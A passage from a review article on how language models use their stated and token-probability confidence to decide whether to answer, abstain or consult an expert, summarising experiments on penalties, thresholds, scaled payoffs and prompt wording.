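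Kumaran measured how well the ratings predicted this decision by calculating how often a randomly chosen answer that the model kept had a higher rating than one it withheld. The same calculation for correct and wrong answers measured how well the ratings predicted correctness. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratings' score was 0.16 higher on average for the decision than for correctness. For confidence based on token probabilities, the two scores did not reliably differ.

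Such a gap can arise even if a rating contains only evidence about correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its ratings will predict the decision perfectly, although some highly rated answers will be wrong. For the four models that answered without extended reasoning, Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median score of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with a score of 0.49.

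The decision whether to withhold an answer seems to form early. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on Gemma 4's internal activity just after it had answered, before the prompt offered the option to withhold. The classifiers predicted the later decision with a score of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with a score of only 0.66. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* had already linked confidence to abstention. Kumaran's result suggests that the confidence a model reports differs from the evidence for its answer.

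This does not prove that the ratings fail to express p. A person can be sure of an answer for bad reasons, and their confidence will then predict their actions better than their accuracy. A model's p could be mistaken in the same way. Token probabilities are also an imperfect measure of the evidence available to a model, especially one that reasons at length before answering.

The finding means that agreement between a model's bets and its stated confidence is weak evidence that either follows correctness, because both could reflect the same readiness to stand by an answer. Kumaran's models had no points at risk, so whether models set stakes the way they decide to keep an answer remains untested. An experimenter could test this by comparing bets with correctness, token probabilities and stated confidence on the same answers.

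## What happens when wrong answers cost more

When a model may decline a question, answering is a bet that its answer is right, and the tester sets the odds by choosing the penalty for a wrong answer, k. To maximize its expected score, the model should answer fewer questions as k grows, keeping only the answers it is most confident in. If it answers the same questions at every penalty, the tester can learn little about its confidence from its decisions.

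### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Wang and colleagues tested ten models released in 2025, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, under different penalties for wrong answers. Their test, RiskEval, takes questions from the benchmarks Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). The prompt stated the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "ABSTAIN", and asked for an answer and a confidence level. Only the penalty changed between versions of the prompt, ranging from 0.1 to 100 points. The models had to work out for themselves how confident they should be to answer rather than abstain.

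When the penalty was raised a thousandfold, the models still answered most questions, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. The steady confidence is a good sign, because the size of a penalty is no evidence about whether an answer is right. But at a penalty of 100, an answer is only worth giving with at least 99% confidence, and the models gave many answers with much lower confidence.

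Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if a program had kept only the answers whose stated confidence reached the threshold. The table shows the results for four models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The scores are points per question divided by 1 + k, which puts different penalties on one scale.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that match the threshold | Score from the model's own decisions | Score with the threshold applied |
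|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning version | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

When the penalty for a wrong answer is 10, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 91%. GPT-5 nano's confidence averaged 51%, and it should have abstained on almost every question, but only 19% of its decisions to answer or abstain matched the threshold. When a decision didn't match, its confidence was about 46 percentage points from the threshold on average. Its score of −0.69 means it lost 7.6 points per question. Answering only when its stated confidence reached the threshold would cut that loss to 0.04 points.

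The threshold helped mainly by preventing answers, so these gains do not show that the stated confidence was good at picking out correct ones. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0, higher than any of the ten models scored on this benchmark even with the threshold. On the arithmetic problems, GPT-5 nano was right more often than its average confidence of 81% implied, and applying the threshold slightly lowered its score.

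Qwen3-Next failed instead because its reported confidence differed from its accuracy by 82 percentage points on average. Its average confidence was above the threshold for a penalty of 10, so about half of its decisions were correct given the confidence it reported. A model this overconfident will answer too often under a heavy penalty even if it applies the threshold perfectly.

The prompt may also have encouraged the models to answer, since it told them to provide their best answer. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a second version that told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, and to abstain if they were not confident enough, but this barely changed how often they abstained.

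### Naming the option to abstain

Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed a scoring rule under which the model does not have to do the calculation. Their prompt instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below a stated threshold. If the threshold is 75%, each abstention earns 0.75 points. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Dongsun Moon tested this rule on short factual questions. The main experiment used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. It tested 12 versions of them, saved at different stages of training.

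With the threshold at 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Moon then added one line, which told them to reply with only an answer or with "I abstain". Abstention jumped to 91%. The average rates at the other thresholds show how little the number mattered:

| Prompt | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
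| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should raise abstention. The line also had a large effect when the prompt contained no scoring rule, so the models were responding to the wording and not to any points at stake.

A possible objection is that abstention rates with the extra line were already too high to rise much. A model that gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right would abstain at every threshold and still obey the rule. The released version of OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave its answers less than a 50% chance on 483 of 500 questions, and only 32% of those answers were right. But the 12 models as a group abstained too much. Moon rescaled their token-probability confidence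 to match their accuracy and applied the 50% threshold to it. By that measure, the models would have answered 46% of the questions and been right on 71% of those. Four other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, had more room to increase their abstentions because they abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the extra line. Raising the threshold still increased their abstentions by at most 3.4 points.

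Moon also used a test that does not require knowing p. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should not answer the same question at 90%. Without the extra line, the models made this reversal on 13.5% of questions on average, and one made it on 40%. Such reversals are consistent with the scoring rule only if the number in the prompt changed the model's confidence in its answer.

### Giving the model its probability of being right

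The models might have ignored the threshold because they had no usable estimate of their own accuracy. Moon tested this by supplying one. Each prompt stated a question, the model's earlier answer, the probability that this answer was correct (from 20% to 95%), and the threshold. The model then had to give the answer or abstain, which only required comparing the two numbers.

When the threshold rises from 50% to 90%, the model's decision should change from "give" to "abstain" for answers with a stated probability between 60% and 85%, but stay the same for answers at 20%, 40% or 95%. Moon measured how far the model's probability of giving the answer fell in the cases where the decision should change, and subtracted the fall in the other cases. A model scores 1 if it follows the rule exactly and 0 if it ignores the threshold. The average score was 0.037.

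A model that responds gradually also scores below 1. Moon calculates that a model with correct cut-offs but a smooth transition around them might score only 0.22. The observed average is well below 0.22.

Some of the models may have discounted the probability stated in the prompt. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, two of the four, gave about as much weight to their own judgment of the answer as to that probability. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability, but its cut-off still rose by less than the threshold did. When Moon removed the question and answer and left only the numbers, the average score rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 versions reached between 0.30 and 0.51. These models could partly make the comparison with numbers alone, but did so much less when the prompt included a real answer.

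Model size may matter, since the larger model responded more strongly to the stated probabilities in three model families. Moon's additional tests covered models with up to 32 billion parameters, so they do not show how the leading models would respond.

### Evidence of a partial response

Kalai and colleagues tested their rule on four frontier models, which abstained more as the threshold rose. But according to Moon's summary, all four still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by always abstaining, at both the 75% and 90% thresholds. Moon's small models, given the same kind of questions, did not detectably abstain more at 90% than at 75%.

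Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions with rewards and penalties. Frontier models refused more questions as the penalty grew, but still too few to maximize their points. They made better decisions about whether to answer when the researchers presented that decision on its own, or divided the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

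These results don't show whether confidence causes a model to abstain. Dharshan Kumaran and four colleagues examined this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and measured their confidence from token probabilities. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it abstained on much better than their difficulty or subject did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to answer as to abstain.

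Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention by changing the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They measured how its activity differed between questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and questions where that preference was weaker. They then added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model processed new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

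The intervention clearly controls abstention, but it may not act on confidence alone. The researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by comparing the model's preferred answer with the abstention option, so the difference in activity between them may partly reflect an inclination to abstain. They estimate that about two thirds of the effect came through a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of choosing to abstain, so it cannot separate confidence from the inclination to abstain.

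In the last part of the study, the models were prompted to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models, a much clearer response than Moon found. But GPT-4o abstained far too often. At a threshold of 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80%. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even when the threshold was 10%. Confidence in the most likely of four options is always at least 25%, so there is never a reason to abstain at a 10% threshold. The prompt may also have encouraged abstention by describing the fifth option, abstaining, as asking an all-knowing model for advice.

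The choice of models and prompts also made abstention more likely. Gemma hardly reacted to the original instructions, so Kumaran and colleagues wrote 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the earlier test. Their results are good evidence that models which abstain tend to do so when confidence is low, but weaker evidence about how readily a model starts to abstain when mistakes carry a larger penalty.

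A model can use its confidence to decide which questions to decline, yet keep the same cut-off whatever the penalty, which helps to reconcile Kumaran's experiment with RiskEval. The prompt in Kumaran's experiment also stated the cut-off, while in RiskEval the models had to work it out from the points.

### Risk stated in words

Models can also change which answer they give when one mistake is worse than the other. *Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested this with GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from it. Some prompts warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk, and others warned about the other answer.

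The researchers measured the response criterion, which is the amount of evidence a model requires before it gives one answer instead of the other. Its formula is the same as for the wagering criterion, but it applies to the first-order answer. The table shows how far the criterion moved, in standard deviations of the evidence, when the warning switched from one answer to the other:

| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral Medium |
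|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 1.56 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Speech or writing | 2.21 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Deleted word | 2.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

All the shifts were away from the risky answer, and GPT-5's were large. In the speech task, its sensitivity was about 2.3 when the prompt did not mention risk. At that sensitivity, the two criteria imply that GPT-5 would correctly classify about 98% of the sentences in one category when the warning was about the other answer, but only about 48% when it was about the correct answer. The other two models shifted less, and in a few cases a warning had no detectable effect compared with a prompt that did not mention risk.

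Most differences in sensitivity were small or uncertain. But GPT-5's sensitivity in the deleted-word task differed by about 40% between some prompts, so a warning can affect sensitivity as well as caution.

Servajean and Servajean conclude that the models can adjust their decisions to the risk. Their experiment can't show whether the adjustment was the right size, because the warnings did not include a number for how bad either mistake would be. GPT-5 also had to choose one of two answers and could not abstain, so avoiding the risky answer meant giving the other. In RiskEval, avoiding a mistake meant giving no answer, which may be harder for a model trained to be helpful.

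### Whether the models ignore losses

The simplest explanation of a flat response is that the models weigh the points they could win but ignore those they could lose, which means s is near zero in the threshold formula. A small but stable s would not be enough to explain it, because abstention would still rise with the penalty. To keep answering at 51% confidence when the penalty is 100, GPT-5 nano would have to give a lost point about a hundredth of the weight of a gained one.

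GPT-5 nano ignores a heavy penalty for a wrong answer, but it does take losses into account in gambles with stated odds, where Marks and Vollberg estimated its s at 1.03. A general neglect of losses therefore cannot explain why it ignores the penalty.

Moon's results point to the same conclusion. Under the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a wrong answer earns 0, so there are no losses to neglect. The abstention rate still stayed flat as the threshold rose, even though each abstention earned more, which would have given a model that cared only about gains good reason to abstain more often.

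The models may neglect the penalty only when they are answering questions. This restates the result more than it explains it, because it leaves open why the penalty stops mattering in that setting.

### Whether they fail to work out the threshold

A model in RiskEval has to turn the penalty into a threshold, estimate its confidence and compare the two while trying to solve a hard problem. It could fail at any of these steps even if its goal is to score well. Models made better choices when Wu and colleagues divided up the task, which supports this explanation.

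Arithmetic alone is unlikely to be the obstacle for the more capable models. RiskEval included reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, which can calculate before they answer, and their abstention rates changed as little with the penalty as those of the other models. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models accept or refuse bets roughly in line with their beliefs when betting is the whole task. Models that can do the calculation may not start it when the prompt asks for an answer.

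For small models, the difficulty goes beyond arithmetic. Moon's prompts stated the threshold, and some also stated the probability, but the models still barely used the threshold. Two of the larger models in Moon's additional tests did better with a stated probability, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 scoring 0.31 on the scale where 1 is perfect. But when they decided about their own answers with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by only about three percentage points. The models did not apply their ability to compare two numbers when one of the numbers was their own confidence.

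A researcher could separate these failures by giving one model the same questions in three versions, the first with the penalty alone, the second with the penalty and the threshold, and the third with the threshold and a confidence figure that the model had stated earlier. If abstention began to follow the stakes only in the second version, the model's difficulty would be converting the penalty into a threshold. If it did so only in the third, the model would be failing to use its own confidence.

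### Whether training has made answering a habit

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual accuracy scores reward guessing because they do not penalize wrong answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that a tendency to always answer explains their results. Ackerman found that some models are biased against delegating, which is consistent with such a tendency.

Moon's extra line, which told models that "I abstain" was an acceptable reply, made abstention common even when no points were at stake. This is what one would expect if the models were following a habit, since a habit can depend on the form of a request without depending on its payoffs.

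*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models answerable and unanswerable questions and, just before the first word of each response, compared the model's preferences for starting an answer and for starting an abstention. This comparison distinguished the two kinds of question much better than chance, but the model still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable ones.

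Nguyen and colleagues traced the models' preference for answering over abstaining to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. Components in the earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and later ones pushed towards abstention, often too weakly to reverse the decision. When the researchers amplified the components that favour answering, the models almost stopped abstaining on answerable questions. Amplifying those that favour abstention barely reduced the number of answers to unanswerable questions, even at a thousand times the normal strength.

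This pattern would explain why models often answer despite internal evidence of doubt. The experiment does not show that training on accuracy scores produced the pattern, because the researchers did not compare models with different training. It also did not vary penalties, and its questions could not be answered from the information available, whereas those in RiskEval have correct answers that the models may not know.

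A habit of answering explains why models rarely abstain, but it explains less well why their abstention rate barely changes with the threshold. Even after Moon's extra line overcame the habit, the models did not follow the threshold. The four models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions could have abstained more or less often as the threshold changed, yet the number in the prompt hardly affected them. The best explanation is therefore that models tend to answer unless the wording invites them not to, and that many also fail to apply the threshold when they decide.

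Moon's attempt to train a model out of this behaviour fits that account. After training on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, OLMo 3 abstained on almost every question at 75%. But it answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% and only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at the 75% threshold from 1% to more than 93%. The new behaviour depended on wording just as much as the old one had. A second version, trained at four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, so more varied training can help, but the same request for brevity still undid its abstention.

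### Why none of this is human loss aversion

A loss-averse person abstains more often than a neutral bettor but still adjusts to the size of the penalty. The models in RiskEval, by contrast, answered too often and did not adjust to it.

The three explanations also differ from loss aversion. Ignoring losses is its opposite. Failing to work out a threshold is a calculation error that someone could make whatever their attitude to losses. Unlike loss aversion, a habit of answering can affect decisions even when there is nothing to lose. The shifts that Servajean and Servajean measured do not show loss aversion either, because both answers risked a loss, and s cancels when a decision compares one loss with another.

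Excessive abstention looks more like loss aversion, most clearly in GPT-4o. Kumaran and colleagues say its caution is consistent with treating errors as worse than unnecessary abstentions. If the instructed thresholds stood for penalties, we could use their fitted formula to estimate s roughly. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold is 46%, which would require an s of about 4.6. At 60% confidence, that threshold is about 10%, which would require an s of about 13. A loss-averse bettor would have the same s in both cases. GPT-4o seems to have had a general preference for the fifth option, which higher confidence only partly offset.

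## What happens when the stakes are enlarged or reworded

Fleming and Dolan's participants placed fewer high bets as the high stake rose from £1 to £10, although they could read the letters just as well. Researchers can look for the same effect in a language model by multiplying all the points in a prompt by the same number, which leaves the best decision unchanged for a risk-neutral bettor. They can also keep the points the same and change the wording around them. Comparing the results of the two changes helps show whether a model reacts to the amount it could lose or to the way the prompt describes it.

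### Multiplying every payoff

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini on the 14,267 factual questions in the PopQA benchmark. Their prompt set the score at 1 point for a correct answer, 0.4 points for "I don't know" and −1 point for a wrong answer. The model had to state its confidence in any answer it gave. When it replied "I don't know", it also had to give its best guess, so the researchers could check whether the guess was right.

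If a correct answer earns R points, a wrong one loses k and abstaining earns A, answering has the higher expected score when p exceeds

τ = (A + k)/(R + k)

With these payoffs, τ is 70%. Multiplying all three by the same number leaves τ at 70%, because the number cancels. The table shows what GPT-5 mini did:

| Points for right, wrong, "I don't know" | Questions answered | Share of answers that were wrong |
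|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 68.9% | 41.8% |
| 10, −10, 4 | 64.0% | 39.1% |
| 100, −100, 40 | 67.8% | 41.2% |
| 1,000, −1,000, 400 | 66.5% | 40.7% |

The drop of five percentage points in the second row is larger than sampling error would explain, but the model did not become steadily more cautious, because it answered more questions again when the payoffs grew further. The result was similar with a version of the prompt that gave no points for "I don't know", where the model answered between 83% and 86% of questions at every scale.

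By contrast, a person with the utility curves used earlier to illustrate Fleming and Dolan's model (a = 0.7, b = 0.9 and s = 2.25) would need 85% confidence to answer at the original payoffs and 95% when they were 1,000 times larger. GPT-5 mini gave most of its correct answers with a stated confidence between 80% and 100%, so a similar shift in its threshold should have been visible. The model could still be loss-averse, because a loss-averse bettor whose utility curves bend equally for gains and losses makes the same choice at every scale.

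### Changing one payoff at a time

A model that barely used the payoffs would also give the same results at every scale. To test how much each payoff matters, Zong and colleagues made one of them 100 times larger and left the other two alone. Their error rates imply the two approximate figures in this table:

| Points for right, wrong, "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Questions answered |
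|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| 100, −1, 0.4 | 1% | about 75% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 99% | 69% |
| 1, −1, 40 | never worth answering | about 43% |

Under the hundredfold penalty, the model should have declined to answer nearly every question, but it answered as many as before. This agrees with RiskEval, in which models kept answering under a penalty of 100. The reward of 40 points for "I don't know" had a much larger effect, though still too small. Even a correct answer then earned 39 points less than "I don't know", yet GPT-5 mini answered 68% of the questions on which its answer or best guess was right.

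Zong and colleagues conclude that the reward for abstaining matters far more than the penalty for an error, which is true of these extreme payoffs but not of the smaller changes they tested. With a 1-point penalty, increasing the abstention reward from 0.2 to 0.8 points raised τ from 60% to 90% but lowered the share of questions answered only from 69% to 65%. Adding the 1-point penalty where there had been none lowered that share by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the reward.

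The first 0.2 points for abstaining had the largest effect in this range. With the penalty in place, this reward lowered the share of questions answered from 85% to 69%, although τ rose only from 50% to 60%. Mentioning a reward for "I don't know" therefore seems to matter more than the exact size of the reward, much as Moon's single line about abstaining mattered more than the threshold.

Instructions that don't mention points had effects just as large. Adding five principles about truthfulness, humility and responsibility lowered the share of questions answered from 69% to 56%. Removing the request for a confidence figure from that longer prompt lowered the share further, to 25%. The payoffs were the same in all three versions.

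The principles raised GPT-5 mini's total from 3,383 points to 4,823, but it would have earned 5,707 by saying "I don't know" to every question. It therefore answered too often for its accuracy, which is the opposite of the error loss aversion would cause.

### Larger stakes and less consistent choices

An earlier experiment did find that the size of the stakes affected how consistent a model's choices were. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave four models 25 rounds of an investment task. In each round, the model divided 100 points between two assets, each with a 50% chance of being the only one to pay out. The number of dollars each point could earn changed from round to round.

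The researchers scored the choices with the critical cost efficiency index, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a set of choices fits any stable preference. Suppose the model has 100 points, and each point earns $1 in asset A or 50 cents in asset B. The model puts everything in B, for $50 if B pays out. In the next round the rates are reversed, and it puts everything in A, again for a possible $50. In each round, it could have had the possible payout it chose in the other round for only 50 points, with 50 left over. The two choices contradict each other unless we treat the model as having had only half its budget, so the index is 0.5. Choices that never contradict each other score 1.

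Wang and colleagues then multiplied the dollar amounts by 10, 100 and 1,000. They report a decline only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They also gave the models a second task, in which the model divided the points between itself and another player:

| Size of the payoffs | Investing | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| 10 times larger | 0.932 | 0.991 |
| 100 times larger | 0.899 | 0.968 |
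| 1,000 times larger | 0.802 | 0.935 |

The average for people in similar investment tasks ranges from 0.88 to 0.98, so at the largest stakes Qwen was less consistent than people usually are.

The decline is not evidence of growing caution, because a very cautious investor could divide the points so that both assets paid the same amount, and would score 1 at any stake. Loss aversion relative to zero cannot explain it either, because every payoff in the task was a gain.

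Qwen may simply have handled the larger numbers badly. The prompt contained a worked example with returns of 80 and 20 cents per point, which the researchers left unchanged when they enlarged the other amounts. Changing the format at the original stakes also made Qwen less consistent. Its score in the investment task fell to 0.902 when it had to choose from a list of 21 allocations, and to 0.739 when all 25 questions came in a single prompt. Wang and colleagues found no comparable drop from format changes in GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, two much more capable models.

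### Paying for help at a guaranteed loss

Where a prompt attaches a loss should matter more than the size of the loss, because the placement determines which choice the loss discourages. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), models could answer a multiple-choice question themselves or submit an expert's answer. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0. Models that consulted the expert also lost points to a fixed fee and a "waiting cost", even if the expert was wrong.

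The expected score from consulting is the expert's accuracy minus the two penalties. If the expert is right 80% of the time and the penalties total 0.1 points, a model should answer for itself when it is more than 70% sure. Answering alone is therefore a bet on the model's own answer, as in the Delegate Game, except that here the model loses points for consulting the expert.

At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, answering alone is the better choice at any level of confidence, because consulting loses at least half a point even when the expert is right, while answering alone can't score below 0. Loss aversion would only strengthen the case for answering alone. Yet all seven open models in the main experiment still consulted the expert, on between 20.8% and 94.1% of trials.

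Raising the penalty for waiting often made the models consult more. Based on the models' calibrated token-probability confidence, raising it from zero to 0.1 points should have reduced consultation by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four of the seven models consultation increased by 12 to 14 percentage points. Six of the seven consulted more at the highest penalty than with no penalty.

Confidence still influenced which questions the models consulted the expert on. With no penalty for waiting, they consulted on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions they were least sure of, and on 0% to 52% of the tenth they were surest of. But they barely took the expert's stated accuracy into account. When help was free and that accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the consultation rate should have risen by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6.

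These seven models had about 2 to 32 billion parameters, and You and colleagues turned off their reasoning. They had also excluded models that almost always or almost never consulted when help was free. A wider comparison of 46 models better shows how common the behaviour is. At the highest cost, 28 of them clearly consulted on more than 5% of questions and 16 on more than half.

The wider comparison included two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, which the researchers tested with experts of 80% and 95% accuracy. They plot these results as curves but don't state the rates. They used 100 questions at each cost for the 80% expert and a different set of 1,000 for the 95% expert, so a gap between a model's two curves could come from the questions rather than the expert's accuracy.

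### Moving the loss and renaming it

If the models based these choices on points, moving the deduction from consulting to answering without consulting should reverse its effect, because consulting would then avoid the deduction. In six of the seven models, the response to the first 0.1-point deduction changed less than it should have. Only Qwen3-32B came close to the full change.

You et al. also applied the deduction only to wrong answers that the model gave alone. This is an ordinary error penalty with consulting as the alternative, so a loss-averse model should consult more than a neutral one. With an expert who is right 80% of the time and a penalty of 1.5 points, a neutral bettor needs 92% confidence to answer alone, and one with s = 2 needs 95%. The models' behavior again changed by less than even neutral betting implies, and in Qwen3-32B and SmolLM3-3B it changed in the wrong direction.

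The wording of the prompt also affected how often models consulted the expert. One version stated that consulting would not lose them points. Adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds increased consultation in five of the seven models, by between 0.7 and 23 percentage points. A zero-second wait takes away neither points nor time, so only the mention of it can explain the increase. Lengthening the wait to 10 seconds, still without a deduction, reduced consultation by 8 percentage points in Qwen3-32B and by less than 2 in two other models.

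Describing a real deduction as a wait had no consistent effect. On 512 science questions, it lowered the consultation rate by 2.6 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and raised it by 4.9 in Gemma 4. In a separate test, the prompt presented the delay as a server's status and set a deduction of 0.01 points per second. The consultation rate of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, fell from 69% to 30% as the delay grew to 20 seconds. At 150 seconds, when consulting guaranteed a loss, it was back up to 71%.

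### Supplying the expected scores

The models could have failed because they did not work out the expected scores. You and colleagues tested this with problems that contained no factual question and gave only the model's supposed accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the cost. All seven models could pick the larger of two numbers at least 98% of the time, but they chose the better action in only 58.5% to 69.0% of these problems, scored so that always choosing the same action would get 50%.

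When the prompt supplied both expected scores, the models chose correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time. Their main difficulty in these problems was therefore calculating the expected scores from the payoffs, not comparing the results.

The same help did not work when the models also had to answer a question. You et al. gave three of them a table with the expected score from answering alone, which is the model's own calibrated confidence, and the expected score from consulting. In the original version of the task, the table lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 6 to 36 percentage points, and none of the three models' scores improved reliably. Unrelated text of the same length lowered accuracy much less.

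In any experiment that infers confidence from a bet, explaining the payoffs before the model answers can change the answer, and with it the probability that the answer is right. Experimenters can avoid this problem by obtaining the first-order answer before they mention the stakes.

In another test, a simple program compared expected scores to choose between answers that the models and the expert had already given. Its choices earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own. The program did about as well when it used a model's average accuracy instead of the model's confidence on each question, so most of the gain came from weighing the points at stake correctly.

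Training also helped, but the models still did not base their choices on expected score alone. After You and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the task, the average number of points lost through bad choices fell by 59% to 87%. They also presented the same question with different combinations of accuracy and point penalty that gave the same expected score from consulting. The models' decisions should have been identical within each set, but they differed in 5% to 10% of the sets before training and in 11% to 31% afterwards.

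### Describing the same result as a gain or a loss

A prompt can also describe the same outcome as either a gain or a loss. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used scenarios such as a disease outbreak that threatens 600 people. In the gain version, one option saves 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. In the loss version, 400 people die for certain under the first option. Each of the four scenarios appeared in both versions.

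All six models, which answered without extended reasoning, chose the safe option less often in the loss version. The drop was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 27 percentage points (from 97% to 70%), and largest for Llama 4 Maverick, at 79 points (from 84% to 5%). This fits Ge and colleagues' earlier finding that conversational models are sensitive to such wording.

People show the same pattern, and curvature is enough to produce it. A person with the exponents used above would save the 200 people in the gain version and gamble in the loss version, whatever the value of s. Loss aversion does not produce the pattern, because s cancels when every outcome is a loss.

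The gap is also little evidence of how far wording would move a betting threshold. In two of the scenarios, both options save one third of the people or equipment at risk on average, and in the other two the odds are too vague to make either option clearly better. Expected value therefore gives a model no firm reason to choose one option, so a small effect of wording could decide every choice. An even-odds bet on an answer that is 90% likely to be right would be a harder test, because expected value clearly favors taking the bet.

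Before choosing, the models could sometimes read cards with more details, such as cost, timing and the worst case. With four cards, GPT-4.1's gap between the two versions shrank from 62 points to 4, while GPT-4o mini's grew from 60 to 66. Most of the details counted against the gamble, so they may have pushed a model towards the safe option in both versions without making it less sensitive to wording.

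Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. When the students had read at most one card before deciding, their choices differed by 19 points between the gain and loss scenarios. But they answered the gain scenarios first, and the two sets covered different topics, so the comparison can't show whether wording affects the models more than it affects people.

### Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks

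Wording can change a model's stated confidence even when the prompt mentions no payoffs. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered questions from eight tasks and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Some prompts began with criticism, such as a claim that the model's last answer was full of mistakes, and others with praise or an irrelevant remark, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

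The last column of the table gives the correlation between the ratings and token-probability confidence:

| Opening of the prompt | Average rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Praise raised the ratings most, but even criticism, which might be expected to lower them, raised them. Since irrelevant remarks had much the same effect as criticism, the models may have been reacting to the extra text as much as to its tone. The increases are small, at most 0.4 points out of 10. The weaker correlation is a bigger problem, because it makes the ratings a poorer guide to which answers the model assigns a high probability.

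Zhang and colleagues also instructed the models to make their ratings reflect their internal probabilities. This did not significantly change the average rating or the correlation.

An experimenter who compares bets under mild and severe warnings should include a version with neutral text of the same length. Otherwise, a change in stated confidence could come from the extra words rather than the risk they describe.

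### Which effects resemble human caution

People applied a stricter wagering criterion when the stake was larger. The closest equivalent in a model would be abstaining more, or betting high less often, as all the payoffs grow together. Zong and colleagues looked for this trend and did not find it, but they tested only GPT-5 mini and used points that existed only in the prompt.

Qwen's inconsistency at large stakes has a looser human parallel. When Fleming and Dolan's participants saw the letters only briefly, their bets distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well at £10 than at £1. Both results show worse decisions when more is at stake, and neither has an established cause. But Qwen was dividing points between assets with known odds, so its results don't measure how well it judges its own answers.

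The other effects are mainly responses to wording. A mention of a zero-second wait, a list of principles or a remark about a toaster changed what models did or reported without changing what they could win or lose. The effect of gain and loss wording resembles a human bias, but a different one from caution about large stakes. The models that paid for help at a guaranteed loss did the opposite of what a loss-averse person would do.

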